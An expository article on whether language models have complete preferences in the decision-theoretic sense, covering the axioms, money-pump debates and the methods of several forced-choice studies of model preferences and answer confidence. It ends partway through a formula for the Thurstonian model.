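# Testing whether language models have complete preferences, and what answer confidence shows

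## What the completeness axiom says and why it is disputed

Completeness is an axiom of expected-utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. It requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them, which rules out having no ranking of the two. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether people's preferences are complete and whether rationality requires them to be.

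Researchers now ask the same question about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual test is a forced choice, in which the model reads two options and must answer "A" or "B". Because the model always gives an answer, researchers look at how consistently it repeats that answer. Some call this consistency confidence and use it as a proxy for completeness. Judging whether that is justified requires an exact statement of the axiom and some idea of how an agent with incomplete preferences would behave.

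### The preference relations and the four axioms

Suppose job x pays $60,000 a year and leaves 20 hours of free time a week, while job y pays $45,000 and leaves 30 hours. Decision theorists start from a single relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≿ y, if it regards x as at least as good as y. The other relations depend on whether weak preference holds in each direction.

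| x ≿ y | y ≿ x | Relation between the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x (x ≻ y) |
| no | yes | strict preference for y (y ≻ x) |
| yes | yes | indifference (x ~ y) |
| no | no | incomparability (x ∥ y) |

Completeness rules out the last row: for all x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x. Philosophers also call incomparability a preferential gap. Someone who thinks the extra free time exactly makes up for the lower salary is indifferent between the jobs and satisfies the axiom, but someone who has no ranking of the jobs, because they cannot say what an hour of free time is worth, violates it. Either person might toss a coin if forced to choose, so forced answers hide incomparability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes this point about the people who rate chatbot answers.

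Completeness is one of four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s. The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A certain outcome, such as a job the agent is sure to get, also counts as a lottery. The formulation below follows *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023).

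- **Completeness.** For all lotteries x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x.
- **Transitivity.** If x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. It follows that strict preference is transitive as well.
- **Independence.** If x ≻ y, then a lottery that gives x with probability p and some third option z otherwise is strictly better than one that gives y with probability p and z otherwise, for any p between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If x ≻ y ≻ z, then some lottery over x and z is strictly better than y, and some other lottery over x and z is strictly worse than y.

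An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that assigns each outcome a number so that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Even one incomparable pair violates completeness and so rules out such a function.

Assigning the same utility to incomparable options usually fails to produce a utility function that represents the agent's preferences. Suppose jobs x and y are incomparable, and let x⁺ be job x with its salary raised by $1,000 to $61,000. The agent prefers x⁺ to x, but the extra $1,000 may well leave x⁺ and y incomparable too. Equal utilities for incomparable options would then give u(x) = u(y) and u(y) = u(x⁺), hence u(x) = u(x⁺), which contradicts the preference for x⁺. The small-improvement test looks for this pattern, in which two options remain incomparable after one is slightly improved. Wentworth and Lorell (2023),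 in *Why Not Subagents?*, make the same argument with pizza toppings and call such preferences strongly incomplete. They also argue that where no such triple of options exists, incomparability can be treated as indifference without harm, and a utility function is available.

### What survives without completeness

Much of utility theory can be developed without the completeness axiom. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not use it. In his theory, if the agent prefers x to y, then x has the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the two are equal. But a higher expected utility for x does not imply that the agent prefers x, because the utility function also assigns numbers to options that the agent cannot compare.

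Two years later, Aumann (1964) published a correction reporting that Theorem B was false as he had stated it. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if a stronger condition replaces the original paper's Archimedean assumption, which serves as a continuity condition. Theorem C needed a corresponding change, and Aumann published another corrigendum in 2019.

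Nobody can recover from a one-way function which pairs the agent had left unranked. Using a set of utility functions solves this. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) prove that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that x ≿ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high an expected utility as y. The result holds when the prizes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets.

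Two functions are enough to see how this works. Measure pay in thousands of dollars and free time in weekly hours, and let

u₁ = pay + hours, and u₂ = pay + 2 × hours.

The first function values an hour of weekly free time at $1,000 of annual salary, the second at $2,000. An agent who is sure that the right rate lies somewhere in this range, and has no view beyond that, would have these scores for the jobs:

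| Job | Pay ($1,000s) | Free hours | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| y | 45 | 30 | 75 | 105 |
| x⁺ | 61 | 20 | 81 | 101 |
| x⁻ | 59 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| x with a large raise | 66 | 20 | 86 | 106 |

Job x scores higher on u₁ and job y scores higher on u₂, so the two are incomparable. Both functions rank x⁺, the version of x with a raise, above x, so the agent strictly prefers x⁺ to x. But x⁺ is still incomparable to y, and so is x⁻, the version with a $1,000 pay cut. Both functions rank the first job above y only when its salary passes $65,000, so the range of salaries that leaves the jobs incomparable can be measured. A fair coin toss between x and y scores 77.5 on u₁ and 102.5 on u₂, so it is also incomparable to each job.

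Transitivity still holds, because if every function ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then every function ranks x at least as high as z. Independence also holds, because taking expectations preserves each function's order. But the agent can no longer compare every pair of options. The representation rules out any option that some alternative beats on every function, and leaves the choice among the rest open.

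The set of functions is not unique. Adding u₃ = pay + 1.5 × hours to the pair above would not change the preferences they represent, because u₃ is the average of u₁ and u₂ and so preserves every ranking they share. Taken alone, u₃ is a utility function of Aumann's one-way kind, and so is any function that values an hour at strictly between $1,000 and $2,000. At $1,200, x scores 84 and y scores 81. At $1,800, x scores 96 and y scores 99. Both functions preserve every strict preference the agent has, but each adds a ranking of x and y that the agent lacks. A single utility function that agrees with all of an agent's preferences therefore does not prove that those preferences are complete.

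### Whether people have complete preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed an individual who, for any two imagined events, "possesses a clear intuition of preference". *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) makes this testable by defining a preference for *a* over *b* as an intuitive attraction to *a* that lasts over a reasonable time and does not shift with irrelevant changes of context. Completeness then means that a person's choices stay the same over that time and across those changes.

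People who face the same pair of options repeatedly often choose differently. A defender of completeness can attribute this to noise around a complete ranking, so Cailloux and Destercke give more weight to systematic changes. In one experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues, 104 people chose between a programme that would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and one that would clean it partly for $250,000. Of these people, 48% chose the full cleaning. Another 170 people supplied a figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and the researchers inferred a preference from it. Only 12% of this group favoured the full cleaning by that measure. Random variation would not produce such a large shift in one direction.

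The result is evidence against completeness if preferences must be stable across ways of asking. Someone who studies only choices, and sets aside judgments of equal value, could still model those choices as complete. Cailloux and Destercke grant that narrowing the setting this way can justify the axiom. How preference is defined matters for language models too, since their answers can also change with the wording and layout of a question.

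### Whether rationality requires it

Evidence about people doesn't settle what a rational agent would do. Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as an ideal. One of his examples compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. Someone may prefer the cocoa when the lottery is likely to give coffee, and the lottery when it is likely to give tea, without having an exact probability at which their preference switches. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, goes further and argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor full transitivity. He requires only the weaker condition that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

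Gustafsson takes the opposite side in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A money-pump argument for an axiom is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates the axiom would, in some possible situation, end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew every offer in advance.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump argument for completeness. Someone offers an agent job y in exchange for its current job, x. If the agent accepts, they offer to swap y for x⁻, which is job x with $1,000 less pay. The agent has no preference between x and y, or between y and x⁻, so it may accept both swaps and end up with its original job at lower pay. An agent that was indifferent between x and y would refuse the second swap, because it would strictly prefer y to x⁻.

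Thornley replies that the agent does not have to make both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. Having given up x, it refuses x⁻ and keeps y. Since it does not prefer x⁻ to y, refusing does not leave it with something it likes less.

He also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy did require this. The agent would have turned down some option x and would now face two others, q, which is worse than x, and r, which is worse than q, with the policy forbidding q. But by transitivity r is also worse than x, so every option the agent could still reach would be worse than x. An agent that foresaw this would never have turned x down.

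Gustafsson's case depends on a principle that he calls decision-tree separability: the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once x is gone, its loss is a sunk cost, and taking x⁻ is no more irrational than keeping y. The mistake must then lie in the first swap, which exposed the agent to a loss and offered no prospect that it preferred to x. But an agent that takes this precaution is open to a more elaborate pump. The agent holds x, and the offers come in this order:

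1. Take x⁻ (a salary of $59,000), or go on.
2. Take x⁻⁻ (a salary of $58,000), or go on.
3. Take y, or go on.
4. Keep x, or take y⁻ (job y with its salary cut to $44,000).

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth step, where it might choose either x or y⁻ because they are incomparable. Continuing at the third step therefore risks y⁻, which is worse than y, and offers nothing preferable to y, so the cautious agent would take y. The second step is then a choice between x⁻⁻ and y, which are also incomparable, so the agent might choose either. Continuing at the first step therefore risks x⁻⁻, which is worse than x⁻, and offers nothing preferable to x⁻. The agent takes x⁻ and pays $1,000 a year, although it could have kept x by declining every offer.

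Each step follows if the agent must ignore the options it has turned down, an assumption called separability. Thornley's policy takes those options into account, so he and Gustafsson disagree more about separability than about the arithmetic of the pump. Gustafsson also asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced artificial agents will be like. For Thornley's purpose, it is enough that such an agent could follow his policy, whether or not doing so is rational. The dispute affects other axioms too, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

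### Whether the agent ends up acting as if complete

Readers of Thornley's post objected that an agent following the policy ends up acting as if it had a preference it is supposed to lack. Once it has turned down x, it will always choose y over x⁻, and an observer who saw only its choices would conclude that it prefers y. Thornley partly agreed in the comments. He said the agent's preferences become complete for practical purposes once, for every incomparable pair, it has turned down something that it strictly prefers to one member of the pair. Depending on the circumstances, that might take a very long time or never happen.

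Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent would have reason to complete its preferences in any case. Wentworth had once defended the view that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated choices (choices that leave an agent worse off in some respect and better off in none), and he credits someone he calls Nate with changing his mind. In their example, two people share a pizza and swap it only when both want to. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. The pair will therefore swap neither mushroom for anchovy nor anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. They can do better with a contract under which the person who ranks anchovy last gives up the veto on the first swap with some probability, and the other person gives up the veto on the second with another probability. If they set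 the probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before, the only net effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell claim that any strongly incomplete preferences leave room for a gain of this kind.

They present this argument as a sketch, and it relies heavily on the assumptions that the two people look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they hold the same beliefs about which offers will come. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, rejects the conclusion. He gives a rule by which the agent compares whole plans and picks any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent following this rule avoids dominated plans, including under uncertainty.

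Petersen answers the charge that such an agent is effectively complete by distinguishing the choices its preferences permit from the one it happens to make. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may arbitrarily set off towards the hay. Its destination is then predictable, but its preferences permitted either one at the outset. For an agent that cannot foresee its later options, Petersen offers a bound on how much completion can occur. If no new options appear, there is none, and if some do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits it. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule merely moves all of the completion to the first moment, when the agent settles on a plan.

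Both descriptions fit the same sequence of choices, so the choices alone can't show which is correct. The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley's proposal for agents that allow people to shut them down relies on preferential gaps. If capable agents tend to close their gaps, the proposal loses the property it depends on.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where z stands for the logits and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose that after a question about the two jobs the logit is 2 for "A" and 1 for "B", and that all other tokens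 have negligible probability. The model then answers "A" with a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, and this probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is finished. If the model writes out its reasoning first, those tokens are random draws too, and different reasoning can lead to a different letter. Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times in fresh conversations and counting the answers, whose shares approach the model's underlying probabilities as the count grows. A fresh conversation contains no record of options that the model turned down earlier, so the model can't follow a policy like Thornley's, which depends on that record, unless the tester includes it in the question.

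## Deciding what a forced choice can and cannot test

A language model asked to choose between jobs x and y, labeled "A" and "B", answers with a letter whether or not it ranks the jobs. Its two possible answers therefore have to represent four possible states of preference.

| State of preference | One answer | Many answers |
|---|---|---|
| strict preference for x | A | all or mostly A |
| strict preference for y | B | all or mostly B |
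| indifference | A or B | any split, including all A or all B |
| incomparability | A or B | any split, including all A or all B |

The rows for indifference and incomparability are identical. If the model answers "A", that is evidence against a strict preference for y, because a model with that preference would choose x only by mistake. The other three states remain possible.

Asking more often does not help to establish completeness. Suppose the tester records job x as at least as good as job y whenever the model chooses x in at least half of its answers. One of the two jobs must reach half, so the recorded relation holds in at least one direction for every pair, even if the answers came from coin flips. Reading the logits directly has the same result, because logits are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other. The problem also arises outside language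 models. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, holds that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness behaviourally.

### Why transitive answers do not settle the matter

A tester might still hope to detect gaps indirectly, because if an agent answers without a ranking, its choices could form a cycle. Four jobs are enough to show when this works: x and y from the earlier example, and x⁺ and y⁺, which are the same jobs with $1,000 more salary. The agent prefers x⁺ to x and y⁺ to y because they pay more. It is again sure only that an hour of free time is worth between $1,000 and $2,000 of salary, so it cannot compare either version of x with either version of y, which leaves gaps in four of the six pairs. The table shows the answers of three agents that share these preferences but fill the gaps differently.

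| Pair | Preference | Agent that takes the higher salary | Agent that takes more free time | Agent with no consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁺ and x | x⁺ | x⁺ | x⁺ | x⁺ |
| y⁺ and y | y⁺ | y⁺ | y⁺ | y⁺ |
| x⁺ and y⁺ | none | x⁺ | y⁺ | y⁺ |
| x⁺ and y | none | x⁺ | y | y |
| x and y⁺ | none | x | y⁺ | y⁺ |
| x and y | none | x | y | x |

The agent that takes the higher salary ranks the jobs x⁺, x, y⁺, y. An agent with complete preferences that valued an hour at $1,000 would give the same six answers. The agent that takes more free time answers like one with complete preferences that values an hour at $2,000. Only the agent with no consistent rule can be distinguished from an agent with complete preferences, because it chooses y over x⁺, x⁺ over x, and x over y, which no ranking of the jobs allows.

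An agent can always fill its preference gaps without creating a cycle. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order, meaning a transitive strict ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, extends to a total order that keeps every existing ranking and ranks the remaining pairs. With a finite list of options, the agent can fill the gaps one at a time. It takes any unranked pair, say x and y, and ranks x above y. It then adds any rankings that transitivity requires, which here means ranking x⁺ above y as well. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would require the agent to have already ranked y above x, and the pair was unranked. The agent repeats these steps until no gaps remain. For infinite sets of options, the proof also uses the axiom of choice.

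The four jobs have six such total orders. There are 16 ways to fill four gaps with one answer each, so the other ten contain a cycle. An agent that tossed a fair coin once for each gap, and then stuck to the result, would look transitive 37.5% of the time. With three mutually incomparable options, the figure is 75%. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that random procedures of choice among three alternatives yield transitivity with fairly high probability, and warn that a small number of cycles doesn't prove that someone has transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

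An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no ranking will soon produce cycles in a large set of options, so large sets make coin tossing easy to rule out. They don't help detect an agent that settles those cases by a consistent rule, and a language model could well be such an agent. Its weights and the prompt together determine the logits, so at a temperature near zero it answers a given question the same way every time. If it has also learned to favour the larger dollar figure wherever it has no ranking, its answers across many jobs will be both repeatable and transitive.

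### Preference as choice and preference as judgement

Whether completeness is testable depends on what "preference" means. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) separates two meanings. If preferring x to y means choosing x when both are on offer, completeness holds by definition, but the choices may form a cycle. If preferring x means judging it to be better, transitivity is much easier to defend, but the agent may have no judgement about some pairs.

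Choices that run in a cycle need not be foolish when they come from incomplete judgements. An agent might keep its current job unless someone offers it one that it prefers. If it holds y, it turns down x⁺. If it holds x, it accepts x⁺ but turns down y. Recorded as choices, these responses are y over x⁺, x⁺ over x, and x over y, the same cycle as in the table. Yet the agent only switches to jobs it prefers, so no series of offers can leave it with a job that it likes less than the one it started with.

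Nishimura and Ok (2018) include both notions in a single model. One relation covers the comparisons the agent finds easy, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The other covers what the agent chooses, and is complete but may be intransitive. For the agent with the four jobs, the easy comparisons are the two between a job and its better-paid version.

If a preference is defined as whatever the model chooses, a forced choice can test whether the model's preferences are transitive, stable and independent of layout. It can't show that they are incomplete, because the model has to pick an option from every pair. If a preference is instead defined as a judgement about how the options compare, completeness can be tested, but this takes more evidence than one pick from each pair.

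A behaviourist would object that if no choice can reveal a gap in an agent's preferences, there is no gap. On this view, an agent that always takes the higher salary when it "cannot compare" values an hour at $1,000, and saying that it lacks a judgement adds nothing. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) provides some mathematical support for this view, although Andrews's aim is to evaluate and train AI systems without labelled data. He relies on theorems showing that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could have produced it. If a model's answers satisfy these axioms, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is irrational.

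One of these theorems, due to the economist Sydney Afriat, concerns purchases at varying prices and incomes. Andrews cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. On an index where a utility maximiser scores 1, the model averaged above 0.997 in every domain. Andrews cautions that the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the model's preferences were complete, because the model had to divide every budget somehow, and an agent that filled gaps in its preferences with a consistent rule would also have scored 1.

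The behaviourist is right about a fixed set of forced choices. But the same agent may act differently when the questions change, and then the gap in its preferences affects its behaviour. Researchers have looked for such effects in people, and *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports evidence of incomplete preferences in people who entertain several probabilities for the same ambiguous event. If an agent's answers, trades and refusals followed its rule in every possible setting, the dispute would have little practical interest.

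### What larger menus add

Economists commonly held that preferences inferred from choices must be complete. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) dispute this. They consider every option an agent would be willing to take from a menu, instead of a single pick, and compare menus of different sizes.

The standard consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose x and y both appear on two menus. If the agent would take x from the first menu and y from the second, the axiom requires that it would also take x from the second. An agent that cannot compare the jobs violates this. Offered only x and y, it would take either. If x⁺ is added to the menu, the agent would reject x, because x⁺ is better than x, but it would still take y. An indifferent agent would reject both x and y, since it would prefer x⁺ to either. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker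 one that lets an agent reject x and still take y, and they build a theory of choice on it, with and without risk.

The theory answers the claim that choice data can never reveal a gap. A tester could approximate it by sampling a language model many times and counting every option it picks more than very rarely as acceptable. But a model that always takes the higher salary would pick x from the pair and x⁺ from the three, which satisfies the standard axiom. The method therefore finds gaps only in agents that choose each option some of the time.

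### A completeness score that measures adherence to the format

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report a completeness score for twelve models. In each prompt, they describe two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), tell the model to reply with "A" or "B" only, and end with "I choose Option". The model answers with one token, without reasoning first. The portfolios come from a grid of 170, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

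For the seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, the researchers read the logits directly. For the five private models they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers at a temperature of 1. They computed six scores, each running from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the total probability of the tokens for "A" and "B". For private models it is the share of responses that contain a valid label.
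- Reflexivity compares a portfolio with itself. The score is 1 if both labels are equally likely and 0 if one label takes all the probability.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity is the share of triples in which the third comparison agrees with the order that the first two imply.
- Continuity checks that the model's preference switches somewhere along a gradual path from a portfolio worse than some reference to one that is better.
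- Independence of irrelevant alternatives checks that the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other four scores varied.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
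| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
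| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that their completeness condition amounts to "menu adherence". They reason that a model without a ranking might produce a token that expresses no ranking. But the prompt forbids such a token, so a model that follows instructions will score close to 1 whether or not it has gaps in its preferences. The score also doesn't depend on how the model divides probability between the labels. A model that answers "A" 99% of the time and one that splits evenly both score 1 if neither writes anything else.

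A low score is just as hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the menu, and the researchers note that some models start an answer with formatting characters such as asterisks. When they reworded the prompt without changing the portfolios, this model's score fell from 0.758 to 0.670. Software that blocks every token except the two labels makes completeness exactly 1 without changing the model. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen attitudes to risk, they included a penalty for probability outside the labels, and completeness rose from 0.902 to 0.996 in one version and 0.991 in the other.

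Any agent should be indifferent between a portfolio and itself, so the reflexivity scores show how a model answers a forced choice when it should have no preference. For GPT-4o, the average share of the less likely label, which is half the score, is under 0.5%. So the model picked the same label nearly every time, even though it was indifferent if it had any attitude at all. Highly consistent answers can therefore come from a habit of favoring one position or label rather than from a preference.

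Buchanan and Foster correct for such habits in most of their other scores by asking each question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose the logit for "A" exceeds the logit for "B" by 3 when portfolio x is option A, and by 1 when portfolio y is option A. The model favours "A" both times, so its answer is position-locked. The correction gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 in favour of x, and they record a strict preference. The corrected number is rarely exactly zero, so nearly every pair gets a ranking.

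Position-locked answers were common where indifference or incomparability would be most likely. Across the seven open-weight models, they made up none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of the comparisons that traded return against risk, and 42% of those in which the two portfolios had equal utility on the model's own estimated scale. A position habit could decide the answer under either indifference or incomparability, so these figures are not evidence for one over the other.

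The transitivity scores rule out random answering, which would score about 0.5 because the third comparison would agree with the first two half the time. A single utility function also explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit differences. But models that fill gaps in their preferences by a fixed rule could produce both results. The low independence scores are a reason for caution in applying Eliaz and Ok's method. Adding a plainly worse portfolio changed the odds between the original two in every model, so a shift after adding x⁺ to a menu of jobs might not be caused by gaps in preferences.

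### A completeness score based on swapped options

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and their completeness test allows a third answer. They ask the model to choose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and tell it to answer only "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Then they swap the options and ask again. A model violates completeness if its choice changes with the order, or if it replies that the options are undecidable or incomparable. The score is the share of questions on which it selects the same option both times.

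The transitivity test uses all three pairs from sets of three options, some of them moral dilemmas. For continuity, Tak and colleagues offer the model a choice between a guaranteed $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, and raise the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. The model should switch from the $20 to the gamble only once. The independence test mixes the same third lottery into both options and checks whether the choice stays the same. In the continuity and independence tests, the researchers tell the model to maximise its money, so those scores depend on how well it pursues a given goal. They generally don't specify a goal in the completeness and transitivity tests.

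Swapping the order of the options detects a tendency to choose by position, which a format score misses. Even then, whether two agents get the same score doesn't show whether they have the same preferences.

| Agent | Answers in the two orders | Buchanan and Foster's score | Tak and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefers x | x both times | high | complies |
| indifferent, takes the first option | "A" both times | high | violates |
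| has a gap, takes the higher salary | x both times | high | complies |
| has a gap, takes the first option | "A" both times | high | violates |
| has a gap and says so | neither option | low | violates |

An indifferent agent that takes the first option satisfies the completeness axiom but fails the test. If an agent has a preference gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, it violates the axiom but still passes by following a consistent rule. The instructions forbid the only answer that would identify a gap.

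The permitted answer "Indifferent" need not mean what the axiom means by it, which is that the two options are equally good. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of Qwen-3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on the choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model writes that it cannot determine which is better without knowing the interest rate, and answers "Indifferent". That is closer to having no ranking than to ranking the sums equally. Offered $20 or $30, it writes that "Indifferent" is probably the correct answer because it cannot choose. This is thin evidence about models in general, since it covers one model's reasoning on two questions.

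Tak and colleagues found that models comply more with the axioms when they reason before answering. This could reflect more settled preferences, or better use of a rule such as picking the larger expected sum. Buchanan and Foster found that prompting four open-weight models to explain their reasoning first increased position bias in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the estimated advantage of one position grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. The two results may differ because Tak and colleagues used models with a built-in thinking mode and scored different questions.

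### How to make completeness testable

The simplest remedy is to offer separate answers for preferring x, preferring y, judging them equal and being unable to compare them. Cailloux and Destercke cite an experiment by Deparis and colleagues (2012) that let people say two options were incomparable. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) compares forced choice with free choice in a laboratory experiment, and lets people select several options from a menu. These methods work only if the agent uses the extra answers as the tester intends, which the Qwen example puts in doubt.

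A tester can avoid depending on the model's vocabulary by altering the options. In the small-improvement test, the tester raises the salary of x slightly to make x⁺, then asks the model to compare x⁺ with y. The raise would break indifference but may not close a gap. The tester must also confirm that the model prefers x⁺ to x, because otherwise the comparison with y is uninformative. This test, too, fails to detect the agent that fills its gaps with the higher salary. As the salary of x rises, that agent switches from y to x at $55,000, even though its gap runs from $55,000 to $65,000. A complete agent that values an hour at $1,000 would switch at the same salary.

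A sequence of choices can provide information that separate questions cannot. Mandler defines indifference and incompleteness from an agent's strict preferences, and shows that a series of swaps between indifferent options never leads to a worse outcome, while a series of swaps between options the agent cannot compare may. If a model makes both swaps in Chang's money pump, from x to y and then to x⁻, it has a gap between x and y rather than indifference. Refusing x⁻ is less informative, because a model that sees its earlier swap in the prompt may be following a policy like Thornley's.

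A tester can also let the agent pay a small amount to postpone the decision. Cailloux and Destercke describe a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) to infer incomparability when the agent pays. An indifferent agent has no reason to pay, since it finds the options equally good. But an agent with complete preferences may pay if it expects to learn something useful before the deadline, so the tester must make clear that no new facts will arrive. With a language model, the payment must also be something the model demonstrably prefers to keep, such as part of the salary in both jobs.

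## Measuring confidence from repeated forced choices

Repeating a forced choice and counting the answers gives a graded measure of confidence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 language models and used the consistency of the answers as a proxy for completeness. They released the paper in February 2025 and a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year.

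### From single answers to an average

The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events. In some of them the model receives a kayak, $10 or a job at Google. Others describe a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take two outcomes, x and y, label them "A" and "B", and ask the model which implied state of the world it would prefer. Tell it to respond with only "A" or "B".
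2. Collect ten separate answers at a temperature of 1.
3. Swap the two outcomes and collect ten more.
4. Pool the 20 answers. The share that goes to the more often chosen outcome is the confidence for that pair.
5. Repeat for many pairs and average the results.

Applied to the jobs x and y from the earlier examples, the counting works like this:

| Behaviour | Picks x when x is "A" | Picks x when x is "B" | Confidence |
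|---|---|---|---|
| always picks x | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| leans towards x | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| leans towards x and towards "A" | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 70% |
| always picks "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |

Pooling hides the difference between the two middle rows, so a tester should keep the counts for each order.

Twenty answers are too few to judge a single pair, because a fair coin tossed 20 times splits 14 to 6 or wider about 12% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that 20 answers measure each pair only coarsely, but they found that asking more often barely changed the utilities they fitted.

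They describe their proxy as covering consistency across "different framings", but only the order of the options varies within these 20 answers. They tested other changes separately, by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, placing them after long software-engineering logs and relabelling the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions. However, correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a new wording moved every answer closer to an even split, the utilities could shrink in proportion and still correlate perfectly, while confidence fell.

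The same caution applies to temperature. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between the utilities they obtained at different temperatures, but lowering the temperature usually raises confidence. If the model has a strong position habit, lowering the temperature can instead reduce confidence. In the earlier example of a position-locked answer, the logit gaps are 3 and 1 in favour of "A". At a temperature of 1, the model picks x in 95% of answers when x is option A and in 27% when x is option B, so its long-run confidence is 61%. At a temperature near zero, it always answers "A", so its confidence falls to 50%.

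### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues also fit a Thurstonian model, which turns the answers into a utility scale. The model treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². On each comparison, the outcome with the higher draw wins. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normally distributed, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability that x wins is therefore

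P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

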